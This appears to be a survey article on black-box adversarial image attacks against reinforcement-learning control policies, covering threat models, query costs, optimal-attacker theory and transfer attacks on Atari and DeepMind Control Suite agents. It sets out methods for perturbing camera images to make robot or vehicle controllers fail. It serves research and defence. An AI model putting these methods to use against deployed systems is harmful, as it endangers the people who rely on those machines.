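# Black-box adversarial attacks on image-based reinforcement learning in continuous control

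## The victim, the attacker and what counts as a sample

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer program learns to act by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and changing its parameters to collect more reward over time. In image-based continuous control, the input is a camera image or a short sequence of images, and the output is a list of real numbers, such as the torques at a walking robot's joints. An adversarial attack on such a program slightly alters the image before the program receives it, so that the program outputs the wrong torques. The attack is white-box if it uses the program's parameters or gradients, and black-box if the attacker works only from inputs and outputs, or from a substitute model.

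Attacks of this kind began with image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) brought them to RL in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, where they altered the screen images given to fully trained Atari agents at test time. Atari agents resemble classifiers because they pick from a short list of joystick moves, whereas a robot controller that outputs torques has continuous actions, and a small error in them may make the robot lose its balance many steps later. An attacker without gradients has to find harmful image changes by trial, and each trial uses robot time, calls to a service or simulator time.

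### Policies, returns and critics

The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. At time step t, the policy π maps the state sₜ to an action aₜ, the function r assigns a reward rₜ, and p gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of it, Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

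A critic is a second network, Q(s, a), that estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm trains the critic partly on its own estimates. After each step, it adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(sₜ, aₜ) and rₜ + γQ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), the reward received plus the discounted estimate of the return from the next step onward.

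### Training a policy from pixels

A single image of a swinging leg does not show how fast the leg is moving, so it is not a full state. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, follow common practice by stacking three consecutive 84×84-pixel colour frames. They divide each pixel value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, DrQ ("data-regularized Q"), is called DrQ-SAC when combined with an older method, soft actor-critic (SAC).

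SAC trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic. For each action dimension, the actor outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, draws a sample from it and squashes the sample to between −1 and 1. Training moves the actor towards actions with high Q-values, while a bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. The critic's target also includes this bonus, weighted by the temperature α: rₜ + γ[Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − α log π(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)].

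SAC alone does poorly on raw pixels. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with five image encoders of between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters and found that returns fell as the encoder grew, a sign of overfitting. Their remedy, DrQ, randomly shifts the training images. Training starts with 1,000 observations collected under random actions, which go into a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. After that, each new observation triggers one update on a random batch from the buffer. The algorithm pads every image in the batch by 4 pixels on each side, repeating the border, and cuts out a random 84×84 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels. A shifted picture shows the same situation and should have the same Q-value, so DrQ averages the critic's target over two shifted copies of the next image and the critic's loss over two shifted copies of the current one. An encoder with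 four convolutional layers, a design from *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), compresses each stack of frames to 50 numbers, which the actor and critic take as input.

Two features of the DrQ recipe matter to an attacker. At evaluation, the policy outputs the mean action without sampling, so one query is enough to learn exactly how it will act on a given image. Random shifts are the only image changes in the training data, so the policy is not trained on adversarial perturbations.

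### The attack, formally

At each step the attacker takes the clean observation sₜ and adds a perturbation δₜ:

s′ₜ = clip(sₜ + δₜ, 0, 1), with |δₜ,ᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

The clip operation keeps the result a valid image. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a study of attackers that learn through a critic, sets the perturbation bound ε at 8/255 for every attack it compares. On the usual 0–255 scale, a colour value of 100 can then become anything from 92 to 108, and a fully black pixel can only get brighter, by at most 8 levels.

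The victim policy, which stays fixed throughout, computes its action from s′ₜ. The world moves on from its true state: the attack repaints the picture and leaves the robot's legs, the ground and the reward function as they were. The attacker then looks for perturbations that

minimise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ ~ π(· | s′ₜ).

Huang and colleagues write the reward as r(s′ₜ, aₜ) in their formula, but in their training procedure the real simulator executes the action and returns the reward, so the problem is the same.

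It also matters where the attacker can alter the image. In the 2017 Atari study, Huang and colleagues often halved a policy's score with white-box perturbations of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. Rounding to 8-bit colour erases a change that small, so only an attacker who alters the image after its conversion to a floating-point array can use it. A perturbation of 8/255 survives rounding, so the attacker can add it to the camera feed. The point of access also matters when frames are stacked. Each frame stays in a three-frame stack for three decisions, and an attacker inside the software could perturb it differently each time, whereas an attacker on the camera cable can perturb it only once.

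An attacker usually aims to lower the victim's return, but can instead try to steer an action into a chosen range. In the SEBA steering experiments, Huang and colleagues pick one action dimension and count a step as a success if the victim's output for it falls inside a target interval. For a simulated cheetah, they use the fourth of six dimensions and an interval from 0.3 to 0.5. All their intervals are 0.2 wide, a tenth of the full range, so an action drawn uniformly at random would land inside 10 per cent of the time. The attacker can recognise success immediately from the victim's output, without knowing the reward. Steering does not necessarily lower the return, since a robot with one torque held in an odd range may keep walking.

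*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) combines the two aims. Its attack first finds the action with the lowest Q-value, then perturbs the observation so that the policy's output moves towards that action. This reduces a problem about future reward to one of steering the current action, but the attacker needs a critic to identify which action is bad.

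### How much access a black-box attacker has

Every attacker in this literature can alter images before they reach the policy. Pan and colleagues reasonably assume that the attacker does not control all of the robot's software, because an attacker who did could send torques directly instead of altering images. Other assumptions about the attacker vary a great deal.

The weakest attacker makes no queries and relies on a transfer attack, with perturbations computed on a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues tried two versions in 2017. In one, the attacker knew the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, but not the random initialisation. In the other, the attacker did not know the algorithm either. The attacks were less effective when the attacker knew less. Both versions let the attacker train in the victim's environment. Inkawhich, Chen and Li consider this unrealistic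 in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). To build a substitute, their attackers can only eavesdrop on the images, or on the images together with actions, rewards or both.

An attacker with query access can do more, because they choose the image and see the resulting action. Some interfaces also return action probabilities or values: a probability for each joystick move from an Atari policy, the mean and standard deviation behind each torque from an SAC policy, or Q-values from a critic. Value access is a questionable assumption in a study described as black-box, because a trained DrQ-SAC policy acts without its critic and a vendor has little reason to ship one.

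Access to rewards is separate, as is control over resets and stepping, which lets the attacker start a new episode and run it with the perturbations in place. Attackers that learn from long-run consequences generally need both. These kinds of access do not fall into a single order from weakest to strongest, since an eavesdropper may see rewards but be unable to query the policy, while someone who owns a copy of the policy can query it without limit but sees no rewards.

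Pan and colleagues name two deployments where query access is realistic, an executable that a company ships to customers and an online service. Query access is harder to assume for a robot in the field. The table lists which kinds of access seem plausible in each case.

| The attacker can use | Shipped executable | Online service | Robot in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries, only a substitute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
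| Actions for chosen images | Yes, in private and without limit | Yes, as long as the operator tolerates the traffic | At most one per control step, and each one moves the robot |
| Action probabilities or values | Only if the program exposes them | Only if the operator returns them | Unlikely |
| Rewards | Only if the attacker defines and measures them | Only if the attacker defines and measures them | Roughly, by watching the robot |
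| Resets and stepping | In the attacker's own simulator | In the attacker's own simulator | Hardly ever |

The shipped executable suits black-box research best, though someone who has the file may also be able to extract the parameters and use white-box attacks. For attacks in the field, Inkawhich and colleagues describe a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, which runs the policy and returns commands on a separate channel. An attacker on the camera link might never see those commands if the second channel is private or encrypted. The attacker can probably see from the roadside whether the vehicle has swerved, which provides a crude reward, but cannot reset the vehicle and repeat the attempt many times.

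### Three costs

An environment step is one tick of the simulator or the real robot, in which an action takes effect and a reward and a new observation come back. A training victim query is one image that the attacker gives the victim policy before the attack begins, to see which action it outputs. Environment steps and training victim queries together make up the training budget. An attack-time query is one image that the attacker gives the victim during the attack, and studies report these queries per step. The count excludes the one evaluation that the victim performs anyway to produce its action.

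The number of queries to the victim and the number of environment steps can vary independently. An attacker who tests a hundred variants of one frozen frame makes a hundred queries and takes no environment steps. An attacker with a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward, needs fewer environment steps but still has to query the victim on each predicted image.

Which of two attacks uses fewer queries can depend on how many episodes are attacked and how long the victim holds each action. Suppose attacker A does no training and tests 100 variants of every frame during the attack, while attacker B makes 100,000 queries in training and none afterwards. An episode lasts 1,000 environment steps. If the victim holds each action for four steps, it reads only 250 images per episode, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out for their own set-up. A then uses 25,000 queries per episode,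 so it matches B's total after four episodes and reaches a million queries after forty. If the victim instead holds each action for two steps, it reads 500 images per episode, and A matches B's total after two episodes.

A total also doesn't show when the attacker makes the queries or whether they require environment steps. In the four-step case, if the environment executed the action from every one of B's training queries, B used 400,000 environment steps before the attack began. That many steps are much harder to collect on a robot than in a simulator. A used no environment steps before the attack, but has to make 100 queries between two camera frames. Which is more efficient depends on whether the attacker is most limited by robot time, the number of queries or the time between frames.

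### The five-task test bed

The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and goals built on the MuJoCo physics engine, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues introduced in a 2018 paper of the same name. *V-Simba* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark. *SEBA* (Huang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) uses five of its tasks, with 84×84 colour images, DrQ-SAC victims and ε = 8/255. The clean returns, measured without any attack, are means and standard deviations over 10 random seeds.

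| Task | What earns reward | Action dimensions | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | Forward speed, up to 10 m/s | 6 | 859 ± 35 |
| Walker Walk | An upright torso, high enough, moving forward | 6 | 944 ± 42 |
| Walker Run | The same at a faster gait | 6 | 718 ± 27 |
| Reacher Hard | The tip of a two-link arm inside a small target | 2 | 871 ± 90 |
| Hopper Stand | A one-legged body holding its torso up | 4 | 850 ± 128 |

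Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, so no return can exceed 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), the manual for the suite's software, says that a perfect score is usually out of reach but anything under 800 is certainly sub-optimal. By that standard, four of the victims are competent, while the Walker Run victim, at 718, is not fully competent. The DrQ agents that Kostrikov and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps reached 660 on Cheetah Run, considerably below the victim here, and 921 on Walker Walk, close to the victim's score.

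Some of these returns correspond directly to behaviour. The cheetah's reward is its speed divided by 10 m/s, capped at 1, so a return of 859 corresponds to an average speed of about 8.6 m/s. An attack that left a return of 100 would leave the cheetah still moving forward at about 1 m/s. Reacher gives a reward of 1 for each step the arm's tip is inside the target, so 871 means that the tip spends roughly 871 of 1,000 steps there. The wide spread on Hopper Stand shows that this victim sometimes does badly even when it is not attacked. Huang and colleagues describe the victims as pretrained and fixed, which does not establish whether the spread over 10 seeds covers ten separately trained victims or ten runs against the same one.

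Frame stacking and action repeat are less certain, because Huang and colleagues give neither setting in the main text of *SEBA*. The perturbation they describe has size 3×84×84, or 21,168 numbers, which matches a single colour frame; a three-frame stack would have 63,504. Kostrikov and colleagues stack three frames and hold each action for four steps on Cheetah Run and two on Walker Walk in one set-up, and for two steps on every task in another. DrQ-v2, the successor algorithm presented in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021), replaces SAC with a simpler actor-critic method. It also uses three-frame stacks and repeats each action twice, and its reported step counts are environment steps, not the policy's decisions. Step counts in *SEBA* may therefore differ from those in another study by a factor of two or four, depending on what was counted as a step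 in each.

A single frame gives an attacker roughly 900 to 3,500 times as many entries to change as the suite's vector states for the same bodies, which contain between 6 numbers (for the reacher) and 24 (for the walker). The test bed is modest in other respects. Yarats and colleagues sorted 24 tasks into easy, medium and hard, kept the hard group for a humanoid with 21 joints, and urged others to drop the easy tasks as mostly solved. *V-Simba* leaves out the easy tasks. None of the five tasks here involves a humanoid or has more than six action dimensions.

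Huang and colleagues measure how visible the perturbations are with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This metric uses a pretrained image-recognition network to extract features from the clean and the altered images, and fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. The FID is then ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the two distributions. A lower FID means that the altered set is closer to the clean one, and the value is zero when the means and covariances match. Two attacks with the same ε can have quite different FIDs, because ε limits the change to each pixel of each frame while FID compares whole sets of images. The network was trained on photographs, so it is an open question how closely FID matches what a person would notice in a rendered picture of a stick-like robot.

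## What mathematical analysis says about attack strength and query cost

An attacker has to plan over the whole episode to reduce the return as much as possible within a given perturbation bound. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that this planning problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which RL algorithms can in principle solve.

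### The strongest attacker is an optimal policy

Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) by adding one element, B(s), to the usual tuple. B(s) is the set of observations that the attacker may substitute for the true state s. Under a perturbation bound, it contains every valid image that differs from s by at most ε at each pixel. The attacker is a function ν that picks an observation s′ = ν(s) from this set. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains such an attacker with RL, distinguishes this setting from the older robust Markov decision process, where the uncertainty is in the transition probabilities.

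The analysis assumes a fixed victim and an attacker who reacts only to the current state, in the same way every time. To this attacker, the victim is one more part of the environment, like the physics engine. The attacker's decision process therefore has the same states as the victim's, but its actions are observations. With s⁺ for the next state, the transition and the reward for showing s′ in state s are

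p̂(s⁺ | s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s′) p(s⁺ | s, a)

r̂(s, s′) = −Σₐ π(a | s′) r(s, a) if s′ is in B(s), and a constant C otherwise.

The attacker's reward is therefore the negative of the victim's reward, averaged over the actions the victim might take on seeing s′. Zhang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, which changes the weights in the average but not the argument.

The proof first makes C so low that no optimal attacker ever leaves B(s). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. An attacker who stays inside B(s) gets at worst −1 per step, or −100 in discounted total. One who leaves it gets C and at best 0 afterwards, so any C below −100 is enough. For an attacker who stays inside, the value V̂ satisfies

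V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) [−r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s⁺ | s, a) V̂(s⁺)], where the inner sum runs over s⁺.

Multiplying both sides by −1 gives the equation for the victim's discounted return under the attack ν. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so −V̂ is the victim's return. The attacker with the highest V̂ therefore leaves the victim with the lowest return from every state.

Standard results then imply that an optimal attacker exists and that at least one optimal attacker is deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising. Defenders have no comparable guarantee, because an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state when each policy faces its own strongest attacker. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, each state has two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1. Without an attacker, the best policy has a discounted return of 100. An attacker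 who can make any state look like any other causes this policy to choose wrongly every time, reducing its return to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state gets 50 with or without the attacker.

The assumption that the attacker's options depend only on the current state fits image stacks poorly, because a perturbation added on the camera cable stays in a three-frame stack for the next two decisions. Adding the last two perturbations to the attacker's state fixes this but enlarges a problem that already has a huge action set. At ε = 8/255, an 8-bit colour value away from the ends of the scale can take 17 values, so one 3×84×84 frame has up to 17²¹¹⁶⁸ permitted versions, a number with about 26,000 digits. The theorem shows that one of them is best at each step, but it gives no upper limit on the number of samples an attacker needs to find it.

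### Choosing the action first and the pixels second

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) reduce the search by using RL only to choose what the victim should do. Their method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), uses the fact that showing the victim s′ in state s has the same effect as replacing its action distribution π(· | s) with π(· | s′). An Atari policy with 18 actions has only 18 probabilities to shift, however many pixels the screen has.

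PA-AD has two parts, a director and an actor. The director is a policy trained with RL that takes the state and outputs a direction in which to move the action probabilities. This direction is a vector with one entry per action, and its entries sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. The actor, an optimisation routine unrelated to the actor in SAC, then searches B(s) for the observation that moves the probabilities furthest in that direction.

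An optimal attack can push the victim's action distribution as far as the perturbation bound permits, because the victim's expected return is linear in the action probabilities. With the rest of the attack held fixed, the expected return from a state is Σₐ π(a | s′) Q(s, a), where Q is the critic value under attack. If the strongest attack moved the distribution only part of the way along a line from the unperturbed distribution, the return could not rise along that line, since otherwise leaving the observation alone would do more harm. Moving further would therefore do at least as much damage, so some optimal attack lies at the outer edge of what the bound permits. For finite state and action sets, Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, combined with an actor that solves its problem exactly, is an optimal attacker.

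Only the actor needs the victim's gradients. The director learns from states, its own directions and the negated rewards, so it can treat the victim as a black box, though it does need environment steps. In practice, the actor computes the gradient of its objective with respect to the observation and shifts every entry by ε according to the gradient's sign, which is the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For stochastic victims, the actor also does not have to match the direction exactly, and its objective instead includes a bonus for moving roughly that way. The optimality proof does not cover either shortcut, and deep RL may not find the best director. Sun and colleagues therefore claim optimality only for the formulation, which their experiments approximate.

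A DrQ-SAC victim at evaluation outputs one vector of torques and no probabilities. For deterministic continuous policies, the director instead names a target action â, and the actor solves

minimise ‖π(s′) − â‖ over s′ in B(s).

The outer-edge argument no longer applies, because reward and motion need not be linear in the torque and the most harmful torque may lie in the middle of the reachable range. Sun and colleagues' main analysis concerns discrete actions, and they justify the continuous version by experiment. If a strongest attacker exists, however, the decomposition can still match it. The director can output whatever action the victim would take under that attacker, and an exact actor can make the victim take it, which leads to the same reward and next state. For the simulated cheetah, the director outputs 6 numbers per step, whereas an attacker that perturbs the frame directly must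 choose 21,168.

Without gradients, an attacker can keep the director but has to solve the actor's problem by querying the victim.

### What a gradient costs in queries

Pan and colleagues estimate gradients by finite differences. Let L(s) be a loss that the attacker computes from the victim's output, such as the squared distance between the current and the target torques. Let eᵢ be an image that is 1 at entry i and 0 elsewhere, and let u be a small step. Then

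L(s + ueᵢ) = L(s) + u ∂L/∂sᵢ + (u²/2) ∂²L/∂sᵢ² + …

L(s − ueᵢ) = L(s) − u ∂L/∂sᵢ + (u²/2) ∂²L/∂sᵢ² − …

Subtracting the Taylor expansion of L(s − ueᵢ) from that of L(s + ueᵢ) cancels the squared terms, so [L(s + ueᵢ) − L(s − ueᵢ)] / (2u) equals the derivative up to an error of order u². Estimating each entry of the gradient this way takes two victim queries, so a gradient over d inputs takes 2d. An attacker who compares every changed image with the same clean one needs only d + 1 queries, but the error is then of order u.

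Two of the simulated bodies that Sun and colleagues attack have vector states of 17 entries, so a gradient takes 34 queries, two per entry. A 3×84×84 frame has 21,168 entries and needs 42,336 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, the gradient takes 34 milliseconds for the vector state and 42 seconds for the image. One gradient per image over a 500-image episode takes about 21 million queries. The number of torques doesn't affect the number of queries, since every query returns all the torques. The same queries show how each torque responds to each pixel, so the attacker can change the target without making more.

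Estimating the gradient of the return also takes environment steps. If the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every frame and measures how each entry in the pattern affects the return, each of the 42,336 evaluations is now a whole episode. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 42 million environment steps. In the SEBA study, Huang and colleagues describe gradient estimation by repeated environment queries as prohibitively resource-intensive and train a critic instead.

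Changing all the pixels at once is an alternative. The attacker draws a random pattern z, with +1 or −1 at each pixel, and computes

g = z · [L(s + uz) − L(s)] / u.

For small u, the quotient is close to the slope of L in the direction z. The average of g over many patterns approaches the true gradient, because the entries of z are independent and each has mean square 1. Two queries therefore estimate all 21,168 derivatives, but the estimate is very noisy, with an expected squared length d times that of the true gradient.

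Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how much this noise slows an optimiser. They consider convex functions on a bounded set, with random noise in each evaluation. R measures the size of the set and G the size of the gradients. After k steps, the expected distance from the minimum value is of order RG/√k with noisy gradients and RG√(d/k) with two function values per step. Getting within κ of the minimum value from function values therefore takes on the order of d/κ² steps instead of 1/κ². This is an increase by a factor of d, which is 17 for the vector state and 21,168 for the frame. If the attacker can evaluate only one point under each draw of the noise, the number of steps rises to the order of d²/κ². Averaging several random directions per step reduces the number of steps but not the number of queries.

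Duchi and colleagues also prove that no other method using two values per step can improve on the √d penalty by more than a constant factor across this class of functions. Neither result transfers directly to an image-based policy. A deep network's loss is not convex in the pixels, so the attacker isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. The lower bound relies on linear functions with random coefficients, whereas a deterministic policy returns the same torques every time it receives the same image. An attacker can reconstruct a noise-free linear policy exactly from d + 1 queries. The rates are a reasonable guide to how the number of queries grows with image size, but not to the number needed for a particular victim.

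### A linear policy

A policy with a single torque a = w·s, on a scale from −1 to 1, is simple enough to calculate both the strength of an attack and its cost. A perturbation δ shifts the torque by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of wᵢ, so the largest possible shift is ε Σ|wᵢ|. With 21,168 pixels, a mean |w| of 0.001 and ε = 8/255, this comes to

(8/255) × 21,168 × 0.001 ≈ 0.66,

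about a third of the full range. Changing any one pixel by ε shifts the torque by only about 0.00003. The attack works because thousands of negligible effects add up.

An attacker with gradients can get the sign of each weight directly. One without them might try a random pattern of +ε and −ε, but most of the effects cancel. If every weight has size 0.001, a random pattern typically shifts the torque by less than 0.005. The best pattern shifts it √d times as much, or about 145 times. Having many pixels therefore makes attacks with gradients stronger, but it also means that an attacker without gradients needs more queries.

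The table compares two ways of finding the signs in this example, again with equal-sized weights. Both start with one query on the clean image. The one-pixel method then measures pixels one at a time and perturbs only those it has measured. The random-pattern method averages the estimates g and moves every pixel by ε according to the sign of the average. After n patterns, each sign is correct with probability about Φ(√(n/d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

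| Queries after the clean image | Shift, one pixel at a time | Average shift, random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.114 |
| 5,000 | 0.157 | 0.248 |
| 21,168 | 0.664 | 0.453 |

With few queries, random patterns work much better than measuring pixels individually, although 1,000 queries still produce only a sixth of the maximum. Measuring pixels individually becomes better once the attacker has enough queries to cover somewhat more than half of the pixels. Random patterns also have a practical advantage, because an interface that rounds torques to three decimals would hide almost every single-pixel effect but usually not the effect of a full pattern.

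The 0.66 depends on the assumed weights. A policy that responds only to average brightness has weights of 1/21,168, and its torque shifts by at most ε, or 0.03, at any resolution. A fairer comparison with a vector state sets the weights so that random inputs of equal variance make the torque vary equally in both cases. A policy with 17 inputs then has weights of about 0.035, and its largest shift at the same ε is about 0.02, about 35 times smaller than the image policy's 0.66. Clipping pixel values to their valid range lowers the image policy's figure somewhat.

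### Flipped choices and graded shifts

In a policy with discrete actions, a perturbation may have no effect on behaviour. An Atari policy computes a score for each joystick move and picks the highest. If the scores are linear and the best move leads the runner-up by a margin m, the attacker can change the choice only when ε exceeds m / Σ|vᵢ|, where v is the difference between the two moves' weight vectors.

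With continuous actions, even a tiny perturbation usually moves the torque a little. What follows depends on the physics and on whether later images lead the policy to correct the error. Take a robot whose sideways offset x changes at each step by a tenth of its action, with a policy that steers back by a = −0.5x. An attack that adds 0.02 to every action gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1(−0.5xₜ + 0.02) = 0.95xₜ + 0.002.

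Starting from zero, the offset rises towards 0.04 and levels off. If the reward falls only when the offset exceeds 0.05, the attack does not lower it. If the images do not show the offset, as on a floor without markings, the policy cannot steer back and the equation becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.002. After 1,000 steps, the same shift has moved the robot 2 units sideways, fifty times as far as before.

Feedback only partly protects the policy. A constant shift of 0.66, the maximum in the linear example, would hold the robot at an offset of 1.32 even when the policy steers back. The reward can also turn a gradual increase in error into a sudden loss of almost the whole return. In the Reacher task, a small constant offset doesn't reduce the return if it leaves the arm's tip just inside the target, but it removes almost all of the return if the tip ends up just outside.

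The direction of the shifts matters as much as their size. If the attack in the example adds 0.02 at one step and subtracts 0.02 at the next, the shifts cancel and the offset settles into an oscillation of about ±0.001. This can happen when an attack maximises the change in each action separately. Sun and colleagues call attacks that do not plan ahead myopic, and contrast them with an attacker who leads the victim step by step into a trap. Feedback also helps discrete policies correct errors, since a paddle that moves the wrong way for one frame can move back. The margin determines the smallest perturbation that has an effect, but the damage over an episode depends on the dynamics for both discrete and continuous actions.

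Zhang and colleagues bound how much discounted return an agent can lose when an attack alters its observations. The bound uses the total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | s′), the policy's action distributions for the true state s and the altered observation s′. This distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward times the largest such distance over all states and permitted observations. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 19,802. Discounted return cannot exceed 100 in that case, so the bound is informative only when the largest distance is below about 0.005. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, any change in the action, however small, makes the distance 1. The bound therefore cannot distinguish attacks that slightly reduce the return from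 attacks that greatly reduce it.

### Gradients with spatial structure

The count of 2d queries comes from treating every pixel as a separate unknown. In a trained convolutional network, neighbouring pixels may have similar effects, and large derivatives may cluster in a few places. Pan and colleagues exploit this with adaptive sampling, which needs fewer queries.

In the linear example, dividing each colour channel of the frame into blocks of 12×12 pixels gives 147 blocks in total. If the attack changes each block as a unit, finite differences take 294 queries instead of 42,336. The attack still reaches the full shift of 0.66 if all the weights within each block have the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the effect within each block cancels, and the shift is only about 0.04. A worst-case bound has to hold for policies with random signs, so it can overstate the number of queries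 needed to attack a policy with smooth gradients by a factor of more than a hundred. How closely a trained image encoder resembles either extreme has to be measured, and may differ between tasks and between frames of the same episode.

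## Attacks computed one frame at a time

Transfer attacks compute gradients on a substitute policy and don't query the victim. Huang and colleagues (2017) tested them on four Atari games with three training algorithms. TRPO and A3C train policies that output a probability for each joystick move, while the deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each move and picks the highest. For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random initial weights and kept up to three whose scores came within 80 per cent of the best. These policies served as substitutes for one another.

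The perturbations came from FGSM, the one-step gradient method. The attack raises the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on the policy's preferred action, which makes that action less likely. A DQN doesn't output action probabilities, so the attack first computes them by applying a softmax to the Q-values.

Substitute policies trained with a different algorithm from the victim's were the least effective, but even they lowered scores considerably in most games, especially at larger ε. When the attack changed a few pixels by a lot instead of every pixel by a little, transfer across algorithms was nearly as effective as using the victim's own gradients in most cases. However, the attacker has to train at least one policy, and each TRPO or A3C policy took 200 million training steps.

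Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, used a substitute against a DQN that was still learning Pong from stacks of four 80×80 frames. The attacker first trains a policy that plays the way it wants the victim to play. It then trains a replica of the victim, starting from random weights, alongside the victim. At each step, the attacker perturbs the next observation so that the replica gives its highest Q-value to the move the attacker wants. A DQN learns from the highest Q-value at the next observation, so the perturbation also distorts what the victim learns. According to *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), the victim's average reward diverged from that of an undisturbed run after 12 epochs. This is evidence that perturbations transfer between DQNs, but an attacker cannot corrupt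 the learning process of a victim whose policy is fixed.

### Copying the victim from recordings

Both attacks above need access to the game in which the victim trains. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) remove that requirement in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. They also object that Behzadan and Munir's evaluation let the attacker periodically sample the victim's parameters and architecture. Their own attacker only watches a trained agent, recording 500 episodes. It then fits a sequence model that predicts the agent's next action, or its next ten, from the current observation and recent observations and actions.

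The model predicted 82 to 97 per cent of a DQN agent's actions correctly on Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, a balancing task whose state is four numbers. Zhao and colleagues then ran FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) on the model. PGD takes several small gradient steps and keeps the result within the perturbation bound. They changed only the current observation, because the victim already holds the earlier ones in memory.

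On Cartpole, both methods changed the victim's action more often than random Gaussian noise of the same size. But neither method lowered the score much more than the noise did, on Cartpole or the two Atari games. A perturbation with an L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail at Pong, while Space Invaders required at least 4.0. Spread evenly over an 84×84 frame, these norms correspond to about 2 and 12 grey levels per pixel.

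Zhao and colleagues observed that the attacks became less effective as an episode went on. They suggest that this happens because the substitute model was trained on recordings of a competent agent. Once the perturbations cause mistakes, the victim enters situations absent from those recordings, and the model's gradients become less useful for the attack.

The same study also perturbed a single frame to change an action several steps later. At ε = 0.3, about ten times the 8/255 used on the five-task test bed, this often changed the action but often did little harm to the score. A study that reports only changed actions may therefore overstate the threat. Zhao and colleagues recommend random noise as a standard baseline for this reason.

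### When transfer fails

In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun (2022) compared the two sources of gradients on A3C victims, using substitutes with different network architectures. The table gives the victims' average scores over ten trials. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term measuring how well the victim still performs, so the ε shown for FGSM does not apply to its perturbations.

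| Game, with ε for FGSM | Clean | FGSM, victim's gradients | FGSM, substitute | C&W, victim's gradients | C&W, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.003 | 20.62 | −21.00 | 19.50 | −19.50 | 20.53 |
| Breakout, 0.0005 | 345.83 | 18.90 | 116.60 | 3.50 | 44.40 |
| Chopper Command, 0.01 | 3,260 | 440 | 1,980 | 250 | 1,890 |

In Pong, FGSM with the victim's own gradients makes the victim lose every point, which gives the lowest possible score of −21. FGSM with a substitute's gradients lowers the victim's score by about one point. Transfer works better in the other two games, lowering the Breakout score by about two thirds and the Chopper Command score by about two fifths.

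Pong was less resistant in an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who attacked a DQN victim at ε = 0.005 and counted the reward over the first 500 frames. The score fell from 6 to −14 whether the gradients came from the victim or a substitute. Their perturbation bound was larger than Yu and Sun's, and they say the substitute in this baseline was trained with the same algorithm as the victim. The victims may also differ in sensitivity, since the 2017 Atari study found that FGSM disrupted DQN policies for Pong more easily than A3C policies. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. An attacker who cannot query the victim has no way to find out in advance whether the attack will transfer.

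### Transfer to continuous actions

With torques as output, there is no preferred move for the cross-entropy to act on. An obvious replacement is the squared change in the torques,

L(s′) = ‖π(s′) − π(s)‖².

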